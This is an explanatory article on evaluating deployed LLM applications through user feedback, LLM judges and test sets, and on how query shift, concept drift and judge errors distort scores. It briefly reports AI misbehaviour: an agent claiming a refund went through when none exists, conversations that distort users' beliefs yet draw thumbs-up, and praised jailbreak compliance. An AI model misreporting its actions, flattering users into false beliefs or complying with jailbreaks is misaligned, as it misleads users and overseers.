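# Feedback Loops for Evaluating Deployed LLM Applications, and Why They Miss Changes in What Users Ask

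## How the feedback loop works and what can change under it

An LLM application is a product that runs on a large language model (LLM), such as a customer-support or coding assistant. It includes the model and the prompts, document retrieval, tools and interface around it. The same question can get differently worded answers on two days, and many wordings can be right. An ordinary software test compares an output with one expected output, so it catches only some failures. Teams therefore evaluate these applications continuously. They collect reactions from users, have a second language model grade samples of the answers, and score each new version before release on a stored set of test queries called the evaluation set.

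Together these activities form a feedback loop, in which what users do with the product this month shapes what the team tests and changes next month. Even so, the tests often fail to keep up with real use, and the scores stay high while the queries behind them stop being typical of what people ask.

Little direct evidence shows how well teams monitor their deployed systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 do not formally evaluate it and only nine evaluate it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic publishing, much of it from vendors.

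### One turn of the loop

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's support assistant that a parcel arrived damaged and ask for a refund. The assistant looks up the order, fetches the refund policy from a document store, perhaps calls a tool that issues the refund, and replies. The application logs all of this as a trace. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, defines a trace as the complete record from the user's first query to the final response, including the retrieved documents and tool calls. The intermediate steps matter because a wrong reply may result from retrieving the wrong document, which the reply alone will not show.

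The next step is to score the answer. The customer may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build LLM products, 17 participants described gathering feedback from end users, including in-app thumbs, and 15 described ongoing work with domain experts, such as lawyers who check legal accuracy. Most customers don't press either button, so teams also use an LLM judge, which is a language model given instructions for grading another model's answers.

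A judge needs checking before anyone relies on it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, did this. Three operations analysts labelled each example, the majority vote became the correct label, and an automatic optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to match those labels. The four judges with reported results matched the analysts on 73% to 89% of examples the optimiser had not seen, which is useful but still leaves a fair number of wrong grades.

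People then read the failures. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose traces let the team locate the stage where a failure occurred. For example, the agent misread what the customer wanted, retrieval missed the relevant rule, or the model had the right evidence and still chose badly. The traces go into review queues and into replay sets, which are stored cases to run again later, but they never directly change the prompts or the knowledge base. This is slower than letting the system edit itself, but the team can see what changed and undo it.

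Some of the failures become test cases. A test case needs a query and a way to tell success from failure, and the second takes more work than one might think. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. An LLM judge checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and relied on the policy it had looked up. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. The code checks are there because an agent can tell the customer that the refund went through when no refund exists in the database.

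Evaluation sets tend to be small. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, and Commey's *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. A busy support service may well receive more kinds of question than that in a day, so somebody has to choose which to include, and that choice reflects the traffic at the time.

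The team then changes the application, usually by editing a prompt, a tool or the documents. It scores the new version on the whole evaluation set, not just on the case it meant to fix, because a change that looks harmless can make other cases fail. In an experiment by Commey, a block of generic rules that looked like good advice was added to the user prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, and its passes on a test of document-based answering fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

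If the score does not drop, developers release the new version, often to a small share of traffic first, which is called a canary release. Nubank started each variant at 1%. The new version produces new traces, and the loop begins again.

The time needed for one turn of the feedback loop varies a good deal. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that updating the models behind Airbnb's support tool took three months when annotators worked from past logs. The cycle shrank to weeks when they had 40 support agents annotate the tool's suggested replies while serving customers, across more than 5,000 cases. They wanted faster updates because product features, user preferences and policies keep changing.

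### Offline evaluation, online evaluation and A/B tests

Offline evaluation runs the application on stored queries, with no user involved. It is quick and repeatable, and it tests the old and new versions on the same queries. One drawback Anthropic lists is false confidence when the tests do not match real usage.

Online evaluation scores live traffic using user ratings, user behaviour, business measures, or an LLM judge that grades a sample of traces. It uses the queries people really send, but these seldom come with a reference answer to grade against, and problems show up only after users have encountered them.

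An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version over the same period and compares the outcomes. Both groups draw on the same traffic, so a change in what people ask does not bias the comparison. A test takes days or weeks and measures only the difference between the versions. If queries get harder and both versions get worse by the same amount, the result does not change.

Offline and online results can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake, because they measure different things. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a support agent. The offline judge scores whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, while the online metric measures whether the customer's problem went away, with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. Before skipping the A/B test, a team needs to know whether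 *improvements* in the offline score predict improvements in the online one. Agreement between the judge and human graders doesn't show that they do.

Across successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent, larger falls in the offline failure rate came with larger gains in customer satisfaction. The two best versions cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and gained 37 points on a survey that asks customers, right after a support conversation, whether they would recommend the service. A version that barely improved offline gained almost nothing on the survey. But this agent handles only one kind of request, "Where is my card?", so the mix of queries could not change much from what the tests covered.

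In Schultzberg's own data, however, the offline score predicted the online result only weakly across 183 experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline tests from a news website. Headlines are very different from support tickets, so this result is little evidence about any particular assistant. Noise can also make a strong relationship look weak. In Schultzberg's worked illustration, offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true online gains, but a team that computed the figure naively from its launch records would get 24%.

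### Query shift and the weighted average

Suppose the team sorts queries into types. Average quality is then a weighted sum:

average quality = sum over all query types of (share of the type) × (quality on the type)

The shares together make up the query distribution. Quality can be any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of answers a careful reviewer would pass.

Let the shop's assistant receive two types. Lookup questions ("When does my order arrive?") need one fact from one place, and quality on them is 0.95. Multi-step tasks ("Exchange one of these two items and send the other to my new address") need several actions in the right order, and quality on them is 0.60. The team built its evaluation set when four queries in five were lookups:

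0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

Customers have since learned that the assistant can do more than look things up, and half of live traffic now consists of multi-step tasks:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775

The system, its prompt and the correct answers are the same in both lines. Only the shares differ, but the failure rate is 22.5% among live queries and 12% on the evaluation set. This is query shift, a change in the query distribution while the right answer to each query stays the same. Statisticians call it covariate shift.

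Query shift does harm only when traffic moves toward types that the system handles worse. The 0.105 gap in the example is the share of traffic that moved (0.30) multiplied by the difference in quality between the types (0.35). If the assistant had been equally good at both types, the shift would not have changed quality. If customers had gone back to simple lookups, the evaluation set would have understated live quality.

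The evaluation set may also favor the worse of two versions, which is a more serious problem than a misleading quality level. Suppose one engineer raises quality on lookups from 0.95 to 0.97, and another raises quality on multi-step tasks from 0.60 to 0.65. The lookup change scores higher on the evaluation set (0.896 against 0.890), but the multi-step change scores higher on live traffic (0.800 against 0.785). A team that ships whichever version scores best on the evaluation set would ship the wrong one.

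Shifts of this kind also occur in real use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied WildChat, a log of a million queries sent to OpenAI models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024. The distribution of English opening prompts changed over time. It also differed between groups of users, and much more between places. WildChat came from a general chatbot, so it cannot show how fast the queries to a shop's assistant would change.

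A slice is any subset of traffic that shares a property, such as query type, language, product feature or the type of server that handled the request. An average can hide differences between slices. For example, the 0.60 on multi-step tasks could be 0.70 for the three quarters of customers who write in English and 0.30 for the quarter who write in Portuguese. If the shop then expands in Brazil, quality on multi-step tasks will fall, and an engineer who looks only at the two query types will search for a fault in the software when the cause is another query shift, this time in language.

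### Concept drift and the stale reference answer

On 1 June the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. Customers keep asking the same question just as often, but the right answer has changed. This is concept drift, a change in what counts as a good answer to the same query.

The evaluation set still holds the old answer. Suppose 5% of its queries concern the refund window, and the assistant used to get all of them right. A version that still promises 30 days keeps its score of 0.88. A corrected version scores 0.83, because the grader marks its correct refund answers wrong against the obsolete references. If the references matched the current policy, the corrected version would score 0.88 and the old one 0.83. A release rule that blocks any drop in the score would therefore block the corrected version.

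Public benchmarks have this problem too. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions with time-sensitive answers from five widely used factual benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers, depending on the benchmark, were out of date by July 2025. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the world's most populous country. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. The figures are approximate because the search method was right only about nine times in ten when annotators checked it. They also cover only questions whose answers can change. Most of a shop's questions about prices, delivery times and policies are of this kind.

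Reviewers can also change their standard for a good answer as they read more answers, even if nothing in the world has changed. The hamel.dev guide calls this criteria drift. In its example, an agent passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires, but then somebody reads a few conversations and notices how frustrating customers find it.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, which includes query shift. The narrower meaning, a change in the correct answers to the same queries, is more useful for someone who maintains an evaluation set, because query shift requires different queries while concept drift requires different answers to the existing ones.

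### Changes in the system itself

The system can also change while queries and correct answers stay the same. Often the team made the change and knows about it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that teams update prompt templates, retrieval pipelines and the documents behind them as a product evolves, and that these updates can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code.

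Other changes come from the company that supplies the model. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the API endpoint, and applications that depend on them may then refuse requests they used to accept or return data in a broken format. The paper cites a measurement of GPT-4 in which the share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Working code could fail this test because of extra formatting around it, but the same formatting would break an application that feeds the output straight into another program.

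*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model behind a name stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, in which the provider removes or replaces the model. Neither necessarily changes behaviour much. The paper notes that GPT-3.5's responses on 18 managerial decision biases stayed largely consistent between an early and a late version.

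### Telling the changes apart

In the formula, query shift changes the share of each query type. Concept drift and system changes both affect the quality of answers within a type, so the formula alone cannot separate them, but rerunning a logged query can. If the assistant gives the same answer as in March and that answer is now wrong, the standard for a correct answer has changed. If the policy is the same but the answer differs by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the system has probably changed.

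Several changes usually happen at once, and there is then more than one correct way to divide a quality loss among them, depending on which is counted first. For example, if multi-step tasks grow from 20% to 50% of traffic while a provider's update lowers quality on them from 0.60 to 0.50, live quality falls from 0.88 to 0.725, a loss of 0.155. Counting the traffic shift first, at the old quality, attributes 0.105 of the loss to the shift and 0.05 to the update. Counting the update first, at the old traffic shares, attributes only 0.02 to the update and 0.135 to the shift.

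*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing such a loss by cause. Its example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method constructs a shared distribution, weighted toward the kinds of people common in both states, and compares the model's errors in the two states on that distribution. Any remaining difference comes from a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. The rest of the loss comes from the change in who the people are.

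The method depends on overlap, as does any comparison between an evaluation set and live traffic. If the shop launches a subscription service and a tenth of customers begin to ask about it, the evaluation set contains no such queries and cannot be used to estimate quality on them. Reweighting does not help, because it applies the live shares to existing test scores and these queries have none.

Running the evaluation set every night will catch a provider's silent update if the set includes the kinds of query that the system handles worse after the update. Query shift doesn't affect the score, because the stored queries, their shares and the system's quality on them all stay the same. Apart from noise, the score is 0.88 every night, whatever customers have started to ask.

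## What users' reactions do and do not measure

Users' reactions come from live traffic, so unlike the nightly run, they cover the new questions and sometimes show a drop in quality that the evaluation set misses. But a reaction depends on the user as well as the answer. When the users or their questions change, reactions can improve with no change in quality, or stay level while quality falls.

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a sign of how satisfied the user is that the team infers from the user's behaviour, such as asking the same question again or keeping a suggested edit.

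| Signal | What the application logs | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji rating | The button, and the answer or conversation it belongs to | Usually within minutes |
| Rephrasing | A message that repeats the last request in other words | With the user's next message |
| Correction | A message that points out an error | With the next message, or later if the user notices the error later |
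| Abandonment | No further message within a time limit | When the limit runs out |
| Retention | Whether the user comes back within a set period | After days or months |
| Accepted or kept edit | A click on "accept", then how much of the text is still there | At once for the click, after days or months for the rest |

### Thumbs and emoji ratings

Few users rate answers, and the published figures are rough. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that users rate 0.5% to 5% of interactions, a range taken from an earlier description of the method it tests. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1% to 3%, also from another source. Emoji reactions can be even rarer. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages get a Love reaction.

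A rating can also be about something other than the answer. A customer who is correctly told that the 14-day refund window has closed may press thumbs-down because they dislike the policy. Another may press thumbs-up when the assistant announces a refund, then find out a week later that there is no refund.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that ordinary events prove a conspiracy against the user. These conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even where users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was below average where users had acted on the assistant's words, but the study's classifier often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret, so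 low ratings are to be expected. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

### Why approval is not the share of good answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month and 80% of them are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 2% of the bad ones, and nobody presses the wrong button.

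thumbs-up: 80,000 × 0.005 = 400

thumbs-down: 20,000 × 0.02 = 400

approval: 400 / (400 + 400) = 50%

Approval is 50%, which is 30 points below the share of good answers, because unhappy users are more likely to press a rating button. Collecting more ratings would not close this gap. It would reduce the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points either way with 800 ratings, but the estimate would stay near 50%.

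The next month's users are new to the shop and report only 1% of bad answers. Thumbs-down ratings fall to 200, so approval rises to 400 out of 600, or 67%, even though the assistant is exactly as good as before.

The relation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of good answers for each bad one. Let k be the chance that a bad answer draws a thumbs-down, divided by the chance that a good answer draws a thumbs-up. Then:

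odds of approval = odds of a good answer / k

In the first month there are four good answers for each bad one and k is 4, so the shop gets one thumbs-up per thumbs-down. In the second month quality is the same but k is 2, so the shop gets two thumbs-up per thumbs-down. If quality had fallen to 67% in the second month, or two good answers for each bad one, approval would have been 50% again, and a team watching the dashboard would have seen no change.

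Query shift can change k as well. A customer whose exchange goes wrong probably complains more readily than one who gets a delivery date that is off by a day, so approval may change when the mix of questions changes. An A/B test avoids much of this problem because both versions receive queries from the same traffic. If k is equal in the two groups, the version with higher approval is better.

Comparisons over time do not have this protection. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated Claude conversations with the potential to distort beliefs or actions rose, and Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any single cause. One possibility they raise is that models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about those mistakes and other kinds of conversation made up more of the ratings.

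Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether an answer has a rating depends on the quality that the team wants to estimate. A common remedy is to group queries by topic, compute the approval rate within each topic, and weight each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of ratings. This corrects for users rating more often on some topics than on others, but not for unhappy users rating more often than happy ones within a topic.

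Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer and rated 62.5% of them good. They simulated users who rated about one answer in six, with unhappy users up to ten times as likely to respond as happy ones. Raw approval was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. Most of the more elaborate models did little better. Each topic supplies only two counts, the ratings and the positive ratings, which are too few to determine three unknowns: the quality, the response rate of happy users and the response rate of unhappy users.

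One model came closer, with an estimate of 55% and a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, because it was given rough values for the thumbs-up rate and for k. The paper says any operator can read both values off the feedback channel, but for k this seems wrong. In the shop's first month, the dashboard shows equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down while k is 4, and an operator can't work out k from those counts without already knowing the quality. The test also somewhat favoured the method, since the simulation drew happy users' response rates from a range centred on 7%, the same value the model was given. An interval 34 points wide would also not reveal the fall from 0.88 to 0.775 in the earlier example.

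A team can estimate k by having reviewers grade a random sample of all answers, including those users didn't rate. But that sample already gives a direct estimate of quality, so the ratings only supplement it.

### Rephrasing and corrections

Many users react in their next message instead of pressing a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and giving the correction, and asking for something the answer left out.

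One study labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS, a log of a website where people compare chatbots. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so they can't show how common feedback is. The WildChat sample is also limited, because it contains only conversations that continued past the first answer.

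Wang and colleagues report far lower figures for WildChat, with dissatisfaction in 12% of 88,920 conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first answer fell short, while others might call it the next step in the work. Wang and colleagues used labels from GPT-4, which applied criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so the labels may reflect some habits of the few people who rate.

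People agree fairly well on whether a message contains feedback. In one study, two of the researchers labeled about 54 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging how well a whole conversation went seems harder. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports agreement of only 0.13 between human annotators on interaction quality.

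Teams can't read every message, so they need software to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with worked examples in its instructions. It found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Current models would probably do better, but a team that tracks a weekly complaint rate should still check its detector against human labels. If the detector misses more complaints in Portuguese than in English, the shop's expansion in Brazil will lower the measured complaint rate even if users are just as dissatisfied.

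Negative feedback sometimes results from a poor prompt. In LMSYS, prompts that led to negative feedback were less specific on average than randomly chosen ones, though in WildChat they were not. Refusals explain little of the feedback, since fewer than 3% of answers were refusals and the rate was nearly the same for praised and criticised answers.

Praise is no safer to rely on. Many of the praised exchanges that Liu and colleagues read in LMSYS were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to break its safety rules. Users thanked the model for complying and encouraged it to go further. A team that trained its application toward praised answers would therefore train it to comply with some jailbreaks. In WildChat, by contrast, prompts that led to praise scored slightly above average for quality, so praise can mean different things in two populations of users.

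Corrections can also be a normal part of working with an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46% of turns, and interrupted it in 4.5%. Yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for overall success, and human annotators gave similar scores on a sample of 100 sessions. The most common type of user had a stable goal and corrected details meticulously. In a product like this, a rise in corrections may mean that the agent got worse or that developers have started to trust it with harder work.

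### Abandonment and retention

Every conversation ends, so an application needs a rule to decide which ones were abandoned, such as 30 minutes without a message. Under that rule, a customer who got the delivery date and closed the window counts as having abandoned the conversation, just like one who gave up and phoned the shop. The rule works better for multi-step tasks such as product exchanges, where the log shows whether the exchange went through. If the share of simple lookups rose again, more conversations would end after one answer, and the abandonment rate would rise even if quality improved.

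Abandoned sessions can also be missing from other measures. Baumann and colleagues had only the sessions that a logging tool captured, which had a mean success score of 73 out of 100. They calculate that the mean would fall to 66 if uncaptured, abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, and to 51 if they made up 30%. The real share is unknown. Among the 50 worst captured sessions, a common failure was a user interrupting and ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

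Retention is the share of users who come back within a period such as 30 days. An application with user accounts can compute it for everyone, so it doesn't depend on who presses a feedback button. But the team has to wait for the period to end, and may have released several new versions by then. Retention is also measured per user, so it doesn't show which answers were good. People also come back for reasons other than the quality of the answers, such as a shop's low prices or an employer that pays for only one coding tool.

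For a support assistant, a customer's quick return may even be a bad sign, because it can mean the first exchange failed. This is why the online metric in Schultzberg's example counts renewed contact against the agent.

### Accepted and kept edits

An application that writes code or emails can log whether the user accepts each suggestion and how much of it remains after editing. The coding tool Cursor uses a signal of this kind. It is much more plentiful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because every suggestion produces data even if the user never rates one.

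In SWE-chat, developers committed 59% of the code that agents produced, meaning they recorded it in the project's history. They decided not to commit most of the rest. The share committed was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code and 56% in sessions where the developer and agent both contributed.

The higher keep rate might reflect better code or less careful reading. Baumann and colleagues do not settle which, but the security scanner they ran flagged about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line in the agent-written sessions as in the shared ones. That fits with less careful reading, although the two groups of sessions may have involved different tasks. Either way, a team that took the higher keep rate as a sign of quality would have preferred the less secure code.

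Some uses never produce this signal. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all of the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. If users move from asking for edits to asking for explanations, the keep rate will cover a shrinking share of the traffic and could stay steady while the explanations get worse.

Teams can follow the code for longer, but then the result depends on how they count. Earlier studies, which tracked code for between three days and a year, disagreed on whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed 854,139 lines in 215 software projects under many combinations of measurement choices. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that code by the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner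 than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, and after allowing for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code or about as long in nearly every analysis.

Changing a line doesn't mean the line was bad, either. One study that Rahman and colleagues review found that developers most often changed AI-generated files to extend a feature.

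### Whether complaints help to improve answers

A complaint rate is a poor measure of quality, but the text of a complaint might help someone fix the answer. Two groups of researchers have tested whether it does and reached opposite conclusions.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each answer that had drawn negative feedback, one using the feedback and one using only the original question. They trained two small open models on these versions and, as a control, on new versions of randomly chosen answers. On MTBench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, models trained on the feedback-informed versions beat the control in three of the four combinations of model and chat log. On WildBench, which consists of longer and harder requests from real users, they lost in all four. The largest loss was for Mistral 7B trained on WildChat, which scored 32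 against the control's 56. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

They also compared the new versions directly, using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. On LMSYS, the version written using the feedback beat the version written from the question alone in 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the feedback, and in 19% when it was given only the original question.

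Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such comparisons are at fault. They extracted negative feedback from a collection of real conversations and used a model to remove complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan when the user hadn't first asked for that. This removed slightly more than half of the feedback. They then had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise 1,000 answers with and without the feedback. A third model, which saw the feedback, judged whether each revision resolved the issue. Feedback raised the resolution rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

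The same third model then acted as an LLM judge and compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. Even when only the feedback-informed revision had fixed the issue, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A separate analysis suggests that this is because revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to favour.

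These figures are uncertain because human agreement with the measure of resolution was low (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 real examples). The measure also somewhat favours feedback-informed revisions, since it is based on whether a revision addressed the feedback, which only one of the two writers had seen. The 34% and 54% depend on the same measure. Where it wrongly counts a problem as fixed, the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. Nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand, because the annotators found the long technical answers too hard to compare.

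A second experiment by the same authors is more reliable. It used 500 difficult questions whose answers contained planted errors, such as the wrong software library, and a short generated complaint that gave the correction. Human agreement with the measure was high, at 0.81. The complaint raised the large model's resolution rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%, as expected, since it contained the fix. However, the judge preferred the large model's repaired answer in only 55% of cases. The blind spot therefore seems to be real, though its size in real conversations is uncertain.

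Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers without training a model, while Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions. The finding about revised answers therefore does not explain away the WildBench result. Whether training on complaints makes an application better in general is still an open question.

The two papers support a narrower use of complaints. A complaint often shows what an answer lacked, and a grader given only the original question may not detect whether a new version supplies it. A team can therefore turn complaints into test cases, after a person checks that each one is correct and would apply to other users. If a customer writes that the assistant didn't mention who pays for return postage, the test should check for that information, because an LLM judge with general instructions might well prefer a smoother answer that omits it.

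## How automated judges score live traffic and where they go wrong

Few users rate answers, and those who do aren't typical. An LLM judge can grade any answer in the logs, so a team can grade a random sample of live traffic, including new kinds of questions. This removes the bias from who chooses to rate, but the estimate of answer quality then depends on how often the judge is wrong, and on which queries.

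### From logged conversations to a pass rate

The team samples logged conversations, and the judge grades each one against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People label some of the same conversations to check the judge. The team then tracks the share of conversations that pass.

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox uses an automated judge to score live traffic from Dash, which answers questions about a company's files. The judge receives the query, the answer, the retrieved text and sometimes a reference answer. It is prompted to check, for instance, whether the retrieved text supports every factual claim, and it returns scores with a short explanation. In one example, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy but 1 for its citations, because it referred to a source that was not in the retrieved text.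 Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference, gave high scores to answers that cited no source.

Dropbox grades live traffic in parallel with users' requests, so the grading adds no delay. Its dashboards show medians over one, six and 24 hours, and a large enough change triggers an alert. For quality scores, a pass rate is probably safer than a median, because if 70% of answers get the top score, the median is the top score however bad the other 30% become.

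Every few weeks the Dropbox team labelled a sample by hand and changed the judge's prompt or model where its scores differed from the human labels. At each release, engineers also manually reviewed 5% to 10% of the stored test cases. For some languages and technical fields, only a specialised judge kept the scores fair, which suggests that a judge's accuracy depends a good deal on the query. Kulkarni and colleagues give no agreement rates, so it is hard to say how large the disagreements were.

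The hamel.dev guide recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, with 100 to 200 labelled examples to develop and test each judge. Between 10% and 20% of these can go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team uses about half of the rest to refine the prompt and keeps the other half for one final test, because a prompt revised many times may fit the examples that guided the revisions and do worse on new ones.

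The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. (The hamel.dev guide treats a failure as the "positive" result, so its true positive rate is specificity here.) If a final test set of 80 answers contains 40 bad ones and the judge fails 32 of them, its specificity is 0.80, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

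The pass rate represents live traffic only if the conversations are sampled at random. Teams also pull conversations that a user or another model has flagged, which is a good way to find failures but overstates how common failures are.

### Noise between runs

A judge can grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. *From weeks to a day* (Saberidokht) reports that in Airbnb's tests, the same judge's score on the same dataset moved by about 1% between runs. Airbnb also had a language model write the reference answers, and about three-quarters of them changed when the model rewrote them from identical inputs. The real differences between versions were only 1% to 3%, so a measured gain of 1% might be random variation.

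One response is to run the judge several times on each answer and take the majority vote. Saberidokht argues against this because the vote only returns the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong, and because the cost grows with every example, version and judge. Airbnb instead stores each reference answer and each grade and reuses them whenever the input is the same, so two versions can differ in score only where their answers differ. More than half of the answers from competing versions were identical strings.

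Storing grades is a sensible fix for comparing versions on a fixed set of queries, but a wrong grade stays wrong once stored. It also helps little with live traffic, where few conversations repeat word for word. A larger sample of live traffic reduces random noise, but a judge that passes one bad answer in five will keep doing so at any sample size.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the team knows how often the judge is wrong in each direction, it can correct the pass rate. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones:

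observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Gathering the terms that contain the true pass rate gives:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 76% of a month's answers:

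(0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

If 80 of 100 answers are good, and the judge passes 72 of the good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, it passes 76 in total.

The denominator, 0.70, is also the factor by which this judge shrinks every change in quality. The fall from 0.88 to 0.775 in the earlier example of query shift would appear on the dashboard as a fall from about 0.82 to 0.74, even if the judge's error rates did not change. For a judge that guesses at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

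Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval that allows for error in both the sample of answers and the human labels. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. An ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

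They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. Correcting for those errors brought the estimated win rate closer to the true one for all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Adding a judge can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. Suppose the shop labels 200 random answers and the judge grades so many that their sampling error is negligible. The corrected estimate of 0.80 then has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, compared with about 5.5 points for the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and human labels alone were more precise in every case. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and on an easier benchmark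 even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help, so newer models may well do better.

With a judge like the shop's, the team saves money later, when it applies the same error rates to the judge's scores each week without paying for new labels. This works only while the error rates don't change.

### When the queries change

Suppose the shop measured its judge in spring and has since launched its subscription service. The assistant answers only 60% of subscription questions well. The judge still passes 90% of the good answers, but it fails only half of the bad ones, because the team wrote the rubric before the service existed. On these questions the judge's pass rate is:

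0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74

and the correction from spring gives:

(0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.77

| Live traffic | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with spring's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old queries only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Half old, half new | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
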